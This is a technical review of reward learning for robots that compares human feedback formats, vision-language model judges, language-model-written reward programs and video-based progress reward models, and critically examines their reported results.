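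The robot first caught the ball after 19 attempts on average when people taught it with pairwise choices, and after 36 when they used star ratings. It caught the ball in 30% of all attempts with pairwise choices and 18% with star ratings. Teaching took about seven minutes in both groups, and people found the two methods equally easy to use.

The two groups used different learning algorithms, one updating the movement after every pair and the other after every ten ratings. To find out whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced the people with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup. The robot then caught the ball in 25% of attempts with the ratings algorithm and 19% with the pairs algorithm. So the advantage of pairs in the first experiment came from the people rather than the algorithm.

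The interviews suggest why. Several participants gave five stars early on when the ball merely touched the cup, then reserved five stars for catches once the robot had managed one. The same attempt could therefore earn five stars at the start and three later. People choosing between two attempts didn't have this problem, because they judged each attempt against the other.

Ratings can still work when people give them inconsistently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people often gave different ratings to rollouts with similar true rewards, which a simulated teacher wouldn't do. But it also reports that, in a simple reaching task, policies trained on ratings from eight people did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings. Reducing the scale to good or bad makes each answer quicker, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement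 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the robot then needs more answers.

### Detailed labels for delicate work

Some tasks seem to need detailed ratings. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to peel fruit and vegetables. Almost every attempt removes some skin, so attempts have to be judged on whether the peel is thin, even and unbroken. One expert labelled the recordings, giving each half second of a stroke one of six thickness categories and the whole stroke a score from 0 to 9 for how the peel looked.

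The researchers trained a reward model to predict a weighted sum of the two labels. They then kept the original policy fixed and trained a small network to adjust its movements, copying the recorded actions most closely where the predicted reward was high. The labels therefore made the existing recordings more useful without new attempts by the robot.

On apples, the success rate rose from 60% to 100% and the average score from 3.8 to 7.1. On potatoes, the success rate rose from 80% to 100% and the average score from 5.9 to 7.3. Each figure comes from only five trials, so the gains in success rate alone could be luck, but the higher scores also suggest an improvement.

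Policies trained on simpler labels did worse than the original policy, which used no human ratings. When the researchers reduced the half-second labels to good or bad, the robot failed every trial. With one detailed reward for the whole stroke, it succeeded in 40% of trials on apples and none on potatoes. The results suggest that delicate work needs detailed feedback about each moment, but also that this training method is fragile.

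Lin and colleagues don't report how long the labelling took. The average stroke in their cucumber demonstrations lasts 46 seconds, or 92 half-second segments. An annotator could probably label several similar segments at once, but this is still far more work than making one choice per pair.

Detailed feedback can be quicker to give if people mark events instead of assigning scores. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, measured this with 12 annotators and 100 recordings of robots doing assembly and other tasks. Scoring progress directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video. Marking where each step ended, and which stretches were clumsy or undid earlier work, took 1.5 minutes. Reviewers accepted 90% of the marked recordings without changes, and 76% of the scored ones.

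A fixed rule turns the annotator's marks into a progress score. If a robot has finished six of nine steps and then drops a screw during the seventh, its progress falls back to 6/9 and rises again as it recovers. The annotator only has to notice that the screw fell, not decide whether progress is now 0.67 or 0.71. The marks don't reduce the effort of judging everything people care about, because they describe progress and clumsiness but not preferences such as wanting the robot to work quietly.

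### Learning from what people do anyway

People can show their preferences through what they do during a task, with no extra effort. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people made pizzas with a robot arm that passed them ingredients. Someone who puts the cheese on before the sauce shows which order they like, and the robot can use that to decide what to pass next.

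Their method, PIE, treats each thing the person does as a choice over everything else they could have done at that point:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s, a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(s, a')}}$$

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the best action. PIE combines this evidence with button presses that indicate whether the robot's last action was acceptable.

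In simulation, combining actions and buttons worked better than using either alone. After ten pizzas, the average error in the estimated preferences was 0.15 for the combination, compared with 0.24 for actions alone and 0.25 for buttons alone. The error rose when the robot used the wrong value of $\beta$.

Twenty-one people then made three pizzas each with a real robot. The error was 0.85 with both sources, 0.91 with actions and 1.01 with buttons, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues urge caution. A robot acting on the learned preferences would have gone against the person's true preferences 33% of the time after learning from actions alone, 47% from buttons alone and 36% from both. In this small sample, the button presses added little to what the robot could learn by watching.

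All the learning was done afterwards on recorded data, so nobody experienced a robot adapting to them. The approach also assumes that people want the same things from the robot as from themselves, and that the robot already knows which features might matter. It suits questions of order and workspace, which affect both partners, but watching how a person adds cheese doesn't show how close to their hand they will tolerate a moving robot arm.

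### Human minutes and robot minutes

| Answer | Human time | What the robot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on five axes (Torne and colleagues) | 2.7 times as long per pair as one overall choice | 75% success, against 33% from overall choices on as many pairs |
| Typed comments (Hirota and colleagues) | 11.3% less per query than choosing between two rollouts | Behaviour that users rated higher |
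| Pairwise choices (Hindemith and colleagues) | About the same as star ratings | First catch after 19 attempts, against 36 |
| Moment-by-moment ratings (Lin and colleagues) | Not reported | Apple peel score up from 3.8 to 7.1 |
| The person's own actions (Candon and colleagues) | None beyond doing the task | 33% of actions against the person's wishes, versus 47% from buttons |

None of these studies measured how many human minutes each method needs to reach the same quality of behaviour, which would be the fairest comparison. The times in the table mostly cover judging alone, so they understate the benefit of getting more from each rollout on a physical robot.

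The invented times used earlier were 40 seconds for a rollout, 20 for a reset and 10 for a decision. If an operator runs the robot while someone else judges the recordings, one overall choice takes 120 seconds of the operator's time and 90 of the judge's, or 210 in total. Judging five axes raises the judge's time to about 243 seconds but leaves the operator's unchanged. The total is then about 363 seconds, or 73 per label, so each label takes about a third as much time as an overall choice, instead of just over half.

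Typed comments gain even more from this because they need only one rollout. The operator's time falls to 60 seconds and the judge's to about 80, for a total of about 140. If each query uses fresh rollouts, an 11% saving in judging time becomes a 33% saving in total human time per query. Hirota and colleagues drew their rollouts from a stock of 32 recordings, so this larger saving didn't arise in their study.

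## Can an AI model do the comparing?

However people phrase their answers, they still have to watch the robot, but a vision-language model (VLM) could watch it instead. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) put a VLM into the ordinary training loop, and researchers still use its method as the baseline for newer ones.

### A question about two images

In RL-VLM-F, a person supplies only a sentence describing the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The system then works like PEBBLE, but with a VLM answering the queries:

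1. The policy practises in a simulator, and the system saves images of what happens.
2. The system picks two saved images at random.
3. The VLM receives both images and the goal. It describes each image, then any difference between them in terms of achieving the goal.
4. A second prompt repeats this description and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if there is no difference or the description is unsure.
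5. The system discards the pairs marked −1 and fits the reward model to the rest.
6. The system rescores all its stored experience, and the policy trains on the new rewards.

Each clip is a single image, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares two scores instead of two sums.

The researchers tested this on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, three Meta-World tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), and three tasks with cloth, rope or water. The VLM answered up to 20,000 queries for each Meta-World task and 10,000 to 12,000 for most of the others, but only 500 for cloth folding, because of a usage quota. On every task except cloth folding, policies trained on the VLM's answers did at least as well as policies trained on a simulated teacher's answers.

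On the sweeping task, the VLM's answers gave better results than the simulated teacher's. The researchers suspect the benchmark's reward was at fault, because it gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for sweeping it into a hole.

*RL-VLM-F* also tried asking the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1, which did worse than comparing images on every task. For the drawer task, most scores were probably 0, so the reward model learned to give 0 to everything. Comparisons avoid this problem because one of two barely open drawers is still open further than the other. But *RL-VLM-F* used Gemini Pro and GPT-4V, which are now several generations old, and its result doesn't rule out scores in general. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) later reported good results from absolute ratings, including on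 real manipulation tasks.

### What a still image leaves out

To make the images from the Meta-World tasks easy to judge, the researchers moved the camera to show the object clearly, started the gripper close to it, and hid the robot's arm so that the VLM would focus on the object. Hiding the arm makes it easier to tell whether the drawer is open, but impossible to tell whether the gripper is holding the handle. A VLM also couldn't tell from such images whether the robot had put its gripper inside a cup, which was what mattered to the user in Tian and colleagues' experiment.

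Even with the arm visible, a still image doesn't show speed. A plate two centimetres above a table can look the same whether the robot is lowering it or dropping it, so a better VLM wouldn't help. The reward model in RL-VLM-F also takes in one image at a time, so it couldn't learn to tell these cases apart even from perfect labels.

Comparing only the final images loses even more information. If a robot drops a cup, picks it up again and puts it in the right place, the last frame may look the same as if it had never dropped it. An image shows how the robot did the task only if its actions left a trace. RL-VLM-F could handle the water task, whose goal included not spilling too much, because spilled water is visible.

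### Three frames and no reward model

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, gave the VLM the first, middle and last frames of each clip. They also removed the reward model, because its mistakes carry over to the policy trained on it. Their method, PLARE, has the VLM compare random pairs of clips from stored recordings and discards the ties. It then trains the policy with the contrastive preference learning of Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, which makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other.

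The researchers tested PLARE on four simulated tasks. Each task had 2,500 recordings, about half of them successful, and the VLM made 10,000 comparisons per task. The table shows success rates and how often the VLM's labels matched the true ones.

| Task | VLM labels correct | Imitating all recordings | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | Same training, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 70% | 62% | 67% | 85% | 87% |
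| Sweep into hole | 69% | 49% | 65% | 66% | 84% |
| Slide plate | 81% | 39% | 49% | 59% | 57% |
| Open safe door | 70% | 58% | 65% | 71% | 85% |
| **Average** | **73%** | **52%** | **62%** | **70%** | **78%** |

PLARE's figures slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers picked the best training setting for each task after seeing the results. With one setting for all four tasks, the average is 69%, still well above RL-VLM-F's.

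The VLM got about 30% of the labels wrong for both the drawer and the safe door. These errors had almost no effect on the robot's performance with the drawer but lowered it by 14 percentage points with the door, so the error rate alone doesn't determine how much harm they do. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over 10,000 labels, whereas mistakes that always favour the same behaviour teach the robot that behaviour. The paper doesn't report which kind the VLM made on each task.

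One way to limit the harm is to use the VLM only to speed up learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) turns VLM preferences into a score $\Phi$ for each situation and adds the change in that score to an existing reward:

$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are successive situations, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the system subtracts what it added at the previous one, so a robot can't gain by going back and forth between situations with high scores. A classic result in reinforcement learning is that this kind of addition doesn't change which policy is best, so wrong labels can slow training but can't change its goal. But someone must still supply the original reward $r$, and if $r$ doesn't reward care or style, the VLM's preferences can't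 add them to the goal.

PLARE also trained a physical Sawyer arm to lift a banana off a plate and to open a drawer. An operator used a keyboard to steer the arm through 100 attempts, about 60% of which succeeded, and the VLM made 1,000 comparisons. PLARE had the highest success rate of the methods compared, in ten trials per method.

This probably saved very little human work, because the operator saw all 100 attempts and could have marked them as successes or failures in less than four minutes. Luu and colleagues don't report how well the robot would have done by imitating only the successful attempts. In simulation, the VLM also took about as long per comparison as a person took per query in the 2017 backflip experiment. It made 10,000 comparisons in ten hours, or one every 3.6 seconds.

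### Two judges and some invented rollouts

PRIMT, the system for which Wang and colleagues estimated labelling costs, uses two AI judges. A VLM receives key frames from each rollout, usually 10 to 20, taken when the robot pauses, moves abruptly or starts a new phase of the task. A language model receives the recorded numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the object.

The researchers used GPT-4o for both judges, and two examples from a door-opening task show why each is useful. In one pair of rollouts, the robot opened the door both times but hesitated and drifted backwards in one. The language model detected this from the numbers, while the VLM judged the pair wrongly because the frames looked similar. In another pair, one robot gripped the hinge side of the door instead of the handle. The VLM detected the mistake, but the language model rated the two rollouts equally.

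Each judge answers several times, with the rollouts in a different order, and the majority answer becomes its label. Its confidence is the average of two numbers: how confident it said it was when giving that answer, and the share of its answers that agreed. If four out of five answers agree with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the result is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The system then combines the two judges' labels using weighted rules:

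- If the judges agree and at least one is confident, keep their label.
- If they disagree, favour the VLM when the frames look very different, and the language model when one robot moves much more smoothly than the other.
- If neither is confident, don't choose a winner.

Giving the frames and the numbers to a single model worked badly, so the rules matter.

PRIMT also invents rollouts. Before training, a language model writes programs that move the simulated robot through 200 plausible attempts, so the first queries aren't just comparisons between random movements. During training, it takes a preferred rollout and spoils it at one point, for example by adding a hesitation before a grasp. An extra loss then teaches the reward model where the difference lies:

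$$\text{loss} = \sum_{t \text{ edited}} \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r_t^{\text{spoiled}} - r_t^{\text{original}}}\right) + \sum_{t \text{ not edited}} \left(r_t^{\text{original}} - r_t^{\text{spoiled}}\right)^2$$

The first part pushes the spoiled moment's reward below the original's, and the second keeps the two rewards equal everywhere else. An ordinary preference label covers the whole clip, so it doesn't show which moment caused the choice.

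The researchers tested PRIMT on two simulated walking or balancing tasks and six manipulation tasks, with up to 20,000 labels each. It beat RL-VLM-F and the methods that used only a language model. Switching from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94% but reduced performance by 16% to 26%.

They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical Kinova Jaco arm. The arm lifted a block in seven out of ten attempts and stacked one block on another in six out of ten. With a method that relied on language models alone, it succeeded in four attempts at lifting and two at stacking. With so few attempts, these differences could be due to luck. The VLM judges did not assess the real arm, so this experiment tests whether the policies transfer to hardware, not whether a VLM can judge a real robot.

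### Did PRIMT match human feedback?

The paper reports that PRIMT performs within 1% to 3% of human feedback at over 92% lower cost. But a simulated teacher gave the "human" feedback, so the policies on both sides of the comparison were trained without any person's judgements.

If a task's reward covers everything that matters, coming close to perfect labels is more impressive than coming close to human ones, because the simulated teacher never makes mistakes and people do. But these rewards measure things like how far a door has opened, not how a particular person wants it opened, so the experiment can't show whether PRIMT would capture that preference.

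The two methods also differed in more than their labels. PRIMT learned from its invented and spoiled rollouts, which the simulated teacher's reward model didn't have, and it performed substantially worse without the spoiled ones. Human labels combined with the same extra rollouts might do better than either method. The result is therefore good evidence for PRIMT as a complete system, but weak evidence that its labels are as good as a person's.

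The gap was also larger on a harder task, a preliminary test in which a simulated two-armed robot had to put a peg in a hole. The robot succeeded 64% of the time when trained with PRIMT, 78% with the simulated teacher and 33% with RL-VLM-F.

The cost saving depends on the assumed price of human labels. For the Meta-World tasks, it is 92% at the middle of the estimated price range and 88% at the bottom.

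### Leaving the uncertain cases to a person

People and models can also share the work. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) starts with an embedding model, which turns an image and a sentence into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. An image scores higher the more closely it matches an instruction such as "open the door". The score is crude, but computing it takes less than 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a query to a large vision-language model.

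Their system, ROVED, adds up the scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the better one. It then checks the label against the reward model. If the reward model gives that label a probability of $P$, their disagreement is

$$D = -\ln P$$

If $D$ is small, the system accepts the embedding model's label. If $D$ is above 6.9, meaning the reward model gave the label a probability below one in a thousand, the system treats the label as wrong and reverses it. It treats the cases in between as uncertain and sends some of them to an "oracle", which can be a person or a large VLM. The oracle's answers train the reward model and improve the embedding model.

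The tests of ROVED covered eight simulated Meta-World tasks, with 30,000 labels per task from the embedding model and the oracle combined. ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels on most tasks, and with 80% fewer on opening a drawer. Using an embedding model already adapted to a related task reduced the need for oracle labels further. In the best case, 2,500 worked as well as 25,000. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED matched RL-VLM-F with half as many VLM queries.

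The paper describes no human annotators, so these savings are in queries to an automatic oracle. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier version of the system and described the oracle's answers as human feedback. The saving in human time would probably be smaller than the saving in labels, because the questions left for people would often be the difficult ones. A script answers a close comparison as quickly as an easy one, but *DAPPER* found that people often can't tell similar clips apart.

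A more serious problem is that ROVED sends a case to a person only when its two models disagree, and one of them was trained mostly on the other's labels. If both give a high score to a robot that yanks a drawer open, the case counts as clear and no person sees it. ROVED begins with 250 oracle labels, but these cover the robot's first few thousand steps of exploration, when it has probably not opened the drawer yet. Sending people a random sample of the supposedly clear cases would catch some of these errors, but it would require more labels.

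### Asking questions the model can answer

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that VLMs often decline to choose between similar clips. With RL-VLM-F's prompt, the order of the clips also affected the VLM's answers, for example by biasing them towards the second clip. SPEAR therefore has the VLM describe each clip separately before comparing them, and encourages it to decline to choose when it is uncertain.

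To avoid wasting queries, SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the VLM will answer, and multiplies this probability by the information gain:

$$\text{value of a query} = P(\text{VLM answers}) \times \text{information gain}$$

A pair worth 0.53 bits with a 30% chance of an answer has a value of 0.16. A pair worth 0.30 bits with a 90% chance has a value of 0.27, so the system asks about the second pair. DAPPER's finding suggests the same rule would be useful with people.

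SPEAR averaged about 88% success on six Meta-World tasks, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F. More than half of that gap comes from one task, opening a drawer, where SPEAR succeeded 87% of the time and RL-VLM-F 11%.

SPEAR also learned three tasks on a physical Mobile ALOHA robot, with the whole training loop running on the hardware. This is the strongest real-world test of the methods above. PLARE's arm learned from stored recordings, PRIMT's policies trained in simulation, and the RL-VLM-F and ROVED experiments used no physical robot. Using a VLM saved SPEAR the work of judging but did not reduce the robot's time.

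### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can also write the reward as a program. In *Eureka* (2023), the model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward programs. The system trains a policy with each one and scores it with a fitness function, a formula that measures how well the policy did the task. It then adds the best program and its score to the prompt for the next round.

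According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's programs were as good as those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, but each round needed several full training runs. Eureka also needs a fitness function. When nobody can write one, a person or a VLM can choose among the trained policies instead. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) taught AI drivers in a racing game. A VLM compared every pair of trained drivers and a person gave feedback only on the best one, so each round needed one human judgement instead of thousands.

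*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to how robots walk. A reward program for trotting might mostly reward forward speed, and a four-legged robot could then score well by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the back ones. After each training run, ROOT gives a video of the resulting gait to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which describes what is wrong with the gait. The system stores every program with its results and the criticism. Language models then decide which earlier program to revise and how.

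The researchers tested ROOT on seven tasks with four simulated robots. People judged only the finished policies, on three of the tasks. They preferred ROOT's behaviour to that of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, not counting ties. The lower figure is barely above the 50% expected by chance. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

Three other VLMs also rated the finished policies from 1 to 5, and some of their ratings were plainly wrong. One earlier method got 3.9 for its trot, although its measured score was 0%. The measured score multiplies separate scores for staying upright, keeping to the right speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so the robot must have failed badly on at least one of them. If the VLM that guides the search overlooks a fault like this, ROOT gets no signal to fix it.

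The researchers also tested ROOT with parts removed on three tasks. Its average measured score was 51% with all its parts, 11% without the record of earlier attempts, and 2% without either the record or the video feedback. These figures appear to come from one search per version and task, so some of the difference may be luck, but the drops are very large.

One of ROOT's trotting policies also worked on a physical Unitree Go2 without further training. Over seven or eight trials per controller, it kept a more regular rhythm than the manufacturer's controller, but the manufacturer's synchronized each diagonal pair of legs more closely.

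Reward programs need measurements, and a simulator can supply any of them exactly. A real walking robot can measure its joint angles but not necessarily its true speed over the ground. For manipulation, the program may need the position of every object, and RL-VLM-F notes that folding cloth would require tracking many points on it. SPEAR also begins training with a reward program, but the program uses only quantities a real robot could measure, such as the distance between two objects. This rough reward gets the robot near the right objects, and the reward learned from the VLM's preferences then replaces it.

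If the policy trains in simulation, as in ROOT, the real robot doesn't need these measurements because it never runs the reward program. That doesn't help with objects that are hard to simulate, such as a bag of crisps, and running ROOT's search on a physical robot would take far too long. Each candidate program for the trotting task used about 98 million training steps. At 50 steps per second, the rate at which the real Go2 ran its policy, one candidate would take about 23 days of continuous walking.

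## Can rewards be learned from video without judging each attempt?

A VLM that compares attempts still has to answer thousands of queries for each task, but a video of a successful attempt provides a rough reward without any queries. If the robot finishes with the cup on the plate, it was probably closer to that result late in the video than early on, so elapsed time can replace a judgement of progress.

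### Elapsed time as a progress score

A progress score runs from 0 for a task that hasn't started to 1 for one that is complete. The shortcut gives frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames the score

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

The frames of an eight-frame video therefore get 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and so on up to 1. This labels every frame of a demonstration without anyone having to watch it. A network learns to predict these numbers from the images and the instruction, and its predictions for a new rollout serve as the reward.

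The formula is accurate only if the robot progresses at a steady rate. In this invented video, it drops the cup and has to start again:

| Frame | What happens | Label $t/T$ | What a person might give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm moves towards the cup | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Gripper closes on the cup | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Cup in the air | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Cup falls back onto the table | 0.5 | 0.1 |
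| 5 | Arm stands still | 0.625 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Gripper closes on the cup | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 7 | Cup in the air | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 8 | Cup on the plate | 1 | 1 |

The labels keep rising through frames 4 and 5, even though the robot loses its progress and then stands still. Frames 2 and 6 look the same but get 0.25 and 0.75. The problem is worse for failed attempts. If the recording had ended after frame 7, that frame would get a score of 1 with the cup still in the air. The shortcut therefore works only on videos that somebody already knows to be successful.

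Some of these errors average out. If the gripper closes on the cup about a quarter of the way through most demonstrations, the network will predict about 0.25 for that image despite one clumsy video. But operators mostly record smooth demonstrations, while a robot in training pauses, drops things and tries again, so the reward model has to score behaviour that is rare in its training data.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for learning robot rewards from video, the earliest of which predate today's VLMs. Early researchers, such as Sermanet, Xu and Levine in 2016 and Chen, Nair and Finn in 2021, used videos of people, which are far more plentiful than videos of robots but show different bodies and ways of touching things. Another 2021 method measured progress by the time elapsed in a demonstration and rewarded the robot for any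 increase. VIP, from 2022, learned to turn images into numbers so that the distance between the numbers for the current image and those for an image of the goal shows how far away the goal is. Later methods asked a VLM to score progress. One of them, GVL, shuffles the frames first so that the VLM can't simply count them.

According to the survey, many recent models still learn from time or frame order, and pauses and setbacks remain a problem. Memory is also a problem. When a robot has to put away several objects, picking up the first can look just like picking up the second, so a model given only a short stretch of video can't determine how much of the task is done.

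### Making failures out of successes

Most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. A reward model trained only on these can do well in training by giving every video full marks. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns successful videos into examples of failure, without running a robot. It starts with Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, and adds rollouts from RoboArena that human evaluators had already scored for progress.

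The main technique is to keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove shows a success if that was the instruction, a complete failure if the instruction was to clean the pot, and partial progress if it was to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did pick up the pepper. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans an instruction for each level of failure. A smaller language model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini then rejects any set that doesn't fit the video.

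The researchers also cut successful videos short at an early, middle or late point and kept the original instruction, so that each clip shows an unfinished attempt. GPT-5 mini again checks the scores, which follow a five-level rubric:

- 1: nothing relevant to the task has changed.
- 2: there is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
- 3: there is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or several smaller ones.
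- 4: the result misses one minor requirement.
- 5: the result meets every requirement.

Lee and colleagues chose five levels after an experiment in simulation. Policies improved more slowly with a learned yes-or-no reward than with a learned progress score, and five levels worked as well as a continuous scale, which is harder for people to use consistently.

The rubric applies to the final state, so, like a comparison of final images, it misses events along the way, such as the robot dropping a cup and picking it up again. RoboReward corrects the false labels that failures get when they are labelled by elapsed time, but it isn't designed to assess how the robot did the task.

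The process gave 45,072 training examples, which the researchers used to train two VLMs with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### The benchmark of 2,831 episodes

The researchers held back some tasks to build RoboRewardBench, a test set of 2,831 episodes covering 14 types of robot. A person checked every episode and discarded it if the score didn't fit the video. This check is useful but limited, because the person saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it, which makes agreement more likely. Discarding the disputed episodes probably also made the test easier than scoring a robot's everyday attempts.

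The table gives the average error, in levels, for seven of the 22 models tested. An error of 1 means a model is typically off by one level, such as giving a 4 instead of a 5.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
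| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

RoboReward 8B came first, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini may have ranked so high partly because it helped filter the data, and an episode was more likely to be kept if GPT-5 mini's assessment agreed with its score. The RoboArena column is a fairer test of the general models because its scores originally came from people watching real robots. RoboReward 8B's lead is wider in that column, but it had also trained on more than 7,000 other RoboArena rollouts from the same type of arm.

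All the general models in this ranking came out in 2025, so it reflects the state of the field at the start of 2026 and probably understates what current models can do. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.2 had a larger error than GPT-5.

It is less clear how much the invented failures help with real ones. When the 4B model was trained without them, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena, the only part with natural failures, stayed at about 0.80. The few thousand natural failures in the training data seem to have been enough for RoboArena. The rest of the benchmark consists largely of relabelled and clipped videos made the same way as the training data, so the large gain there partly reflects the model learning that method.

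### RoboReward on a real arm

Lee and colleagues then used the 8B model to train a WidowX robot arm on two tasks it hadn't seen, putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. The arm started with a policy trained on other recordings and received a reward only at the end of each attempt. The researchers compared three sources of reward and tested each final policy 20 times per task.

| Reward from | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
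|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and one that succeeds in 15 could have a rate from about 53% to 89%. If the human-trained and RoboReward-trained policies were equally good at moving the monkey, a gap this large would still occur about one time in five. On the drawer, the two differ by only two trials. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is more convincing, particularly for the monkey. Each percentage also appears to come from a single training run, and a second run might have produced a different result.

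The comparison also slightly favours the models because both gave scores from 1 to 5, while the person gave only a yes or no. Graded scores helped in simulation, so human scores on the same scale might have worked even better.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was trained specifically to judge robot progress, but it still made basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When asked to describe that video, it described fingers closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and a 5 to another attempt that ended with the monkey hanging above the towel.

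The training length gives an estimate of how much human work RoboReward saved. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, and an attempt took at most 70 steps, so the robot made at least

$$\frac{6{,}000}{70} \approx 86$$

attempts per task, after 20 more to get started. That is about 106 labels, or somewhat more if successful attempts ended early. At two seconds for each yes or no, a person could have supplied them all in under four minutes. In return for those four minutes, the robot's measured failure rate on the monkey task doubled, from 25% to 50%. The saving would matter more if nobody had to stand by to put the monkey back.

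### Adding comparisons to the progress score

RoboReward needs a score for every training video. A failed attempt is hard to score, but it went worse than a successful one. The reward model in *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) learns from successful videos how to estimate progress, and it learns from unscored failures by comparing them with successes.

They gathered just over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, together with videos of people. The network trains on three losses at once:

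$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}$$

The progress loss uses the $t/T$ labels, but only for successful demonstrations. The success loss trains the network to recognise when the task is complete. The preference loss trains it to predict which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. The network gets eight frames from each video, so that it can't pick the better attempt by its length.

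Nobody had to judge any pairs for this. The researchers generated the preference labels in three ways:

- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of some other task, which also gets a progress score of 0 throughout.
- A video played forwards beats a version that runs forwards and then partly rewinds.

Rewinding a video of a successful attempt produces an example of a robot undoing its own work. For example, an eight-frame clip might show frames 1 to 6 of a demonstration and then frames 5 and 4 again. Its progress labels would be 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5, so the network also trains on examples of falling progress. But rewound videos can differ from real failures. The gripper carries a cup neatly back to the table, whereas a cup that the robot actually drops falls, rolls and perhaps breaks. Zhang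 and colleagues warn that a model can learn to rely on such unrealistic details.

Scoring frames by elapsed time also needed some human correction, because operators often let the recording run on after the task is done. In one dataset, the task was typically finished 70% of the way through, so frame 6 of an eight-frame video would get 0.75 even though the robot had already finished. The researchers looked at ten recordings from each source, marked where the task ended, and gave every later frame a score of 1. This took about two minutes per source. Where the end points varied too much, they used the videos only for comparisons.

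### What the comparisons added

To score a new rollout, Robometer predicts progress from that one video and uses the prediction as the reward, without comparing the rollout with anything else. The preference loss helps because all three predictions come from the same network, so learning to tell good attempts from bad ones also changes the progress scores.

Liang and colleagues measured this on new recordings from three universities, with people labelling attempts as failed, mediocre or successful. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model orders every pair of attempts correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. A model trained with only the progress loss scored about 0.3. Adding comparisons raised the score to just over 0.5 without any failed attempts in the training data, and to 0.64 with them. If there are no ties, the rise from 0.3 to 0.64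 means that the share of pairs ordered correctly went from 65% to 82%. Of the three kinds of comparison, rewinding mattered most, and the score fell to 0.48 without it.

The network also has to take both videos as input together. When the researchers had it score each video separately and linked the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, as most preference learning does, Kendall's tau fell to about 0.33.

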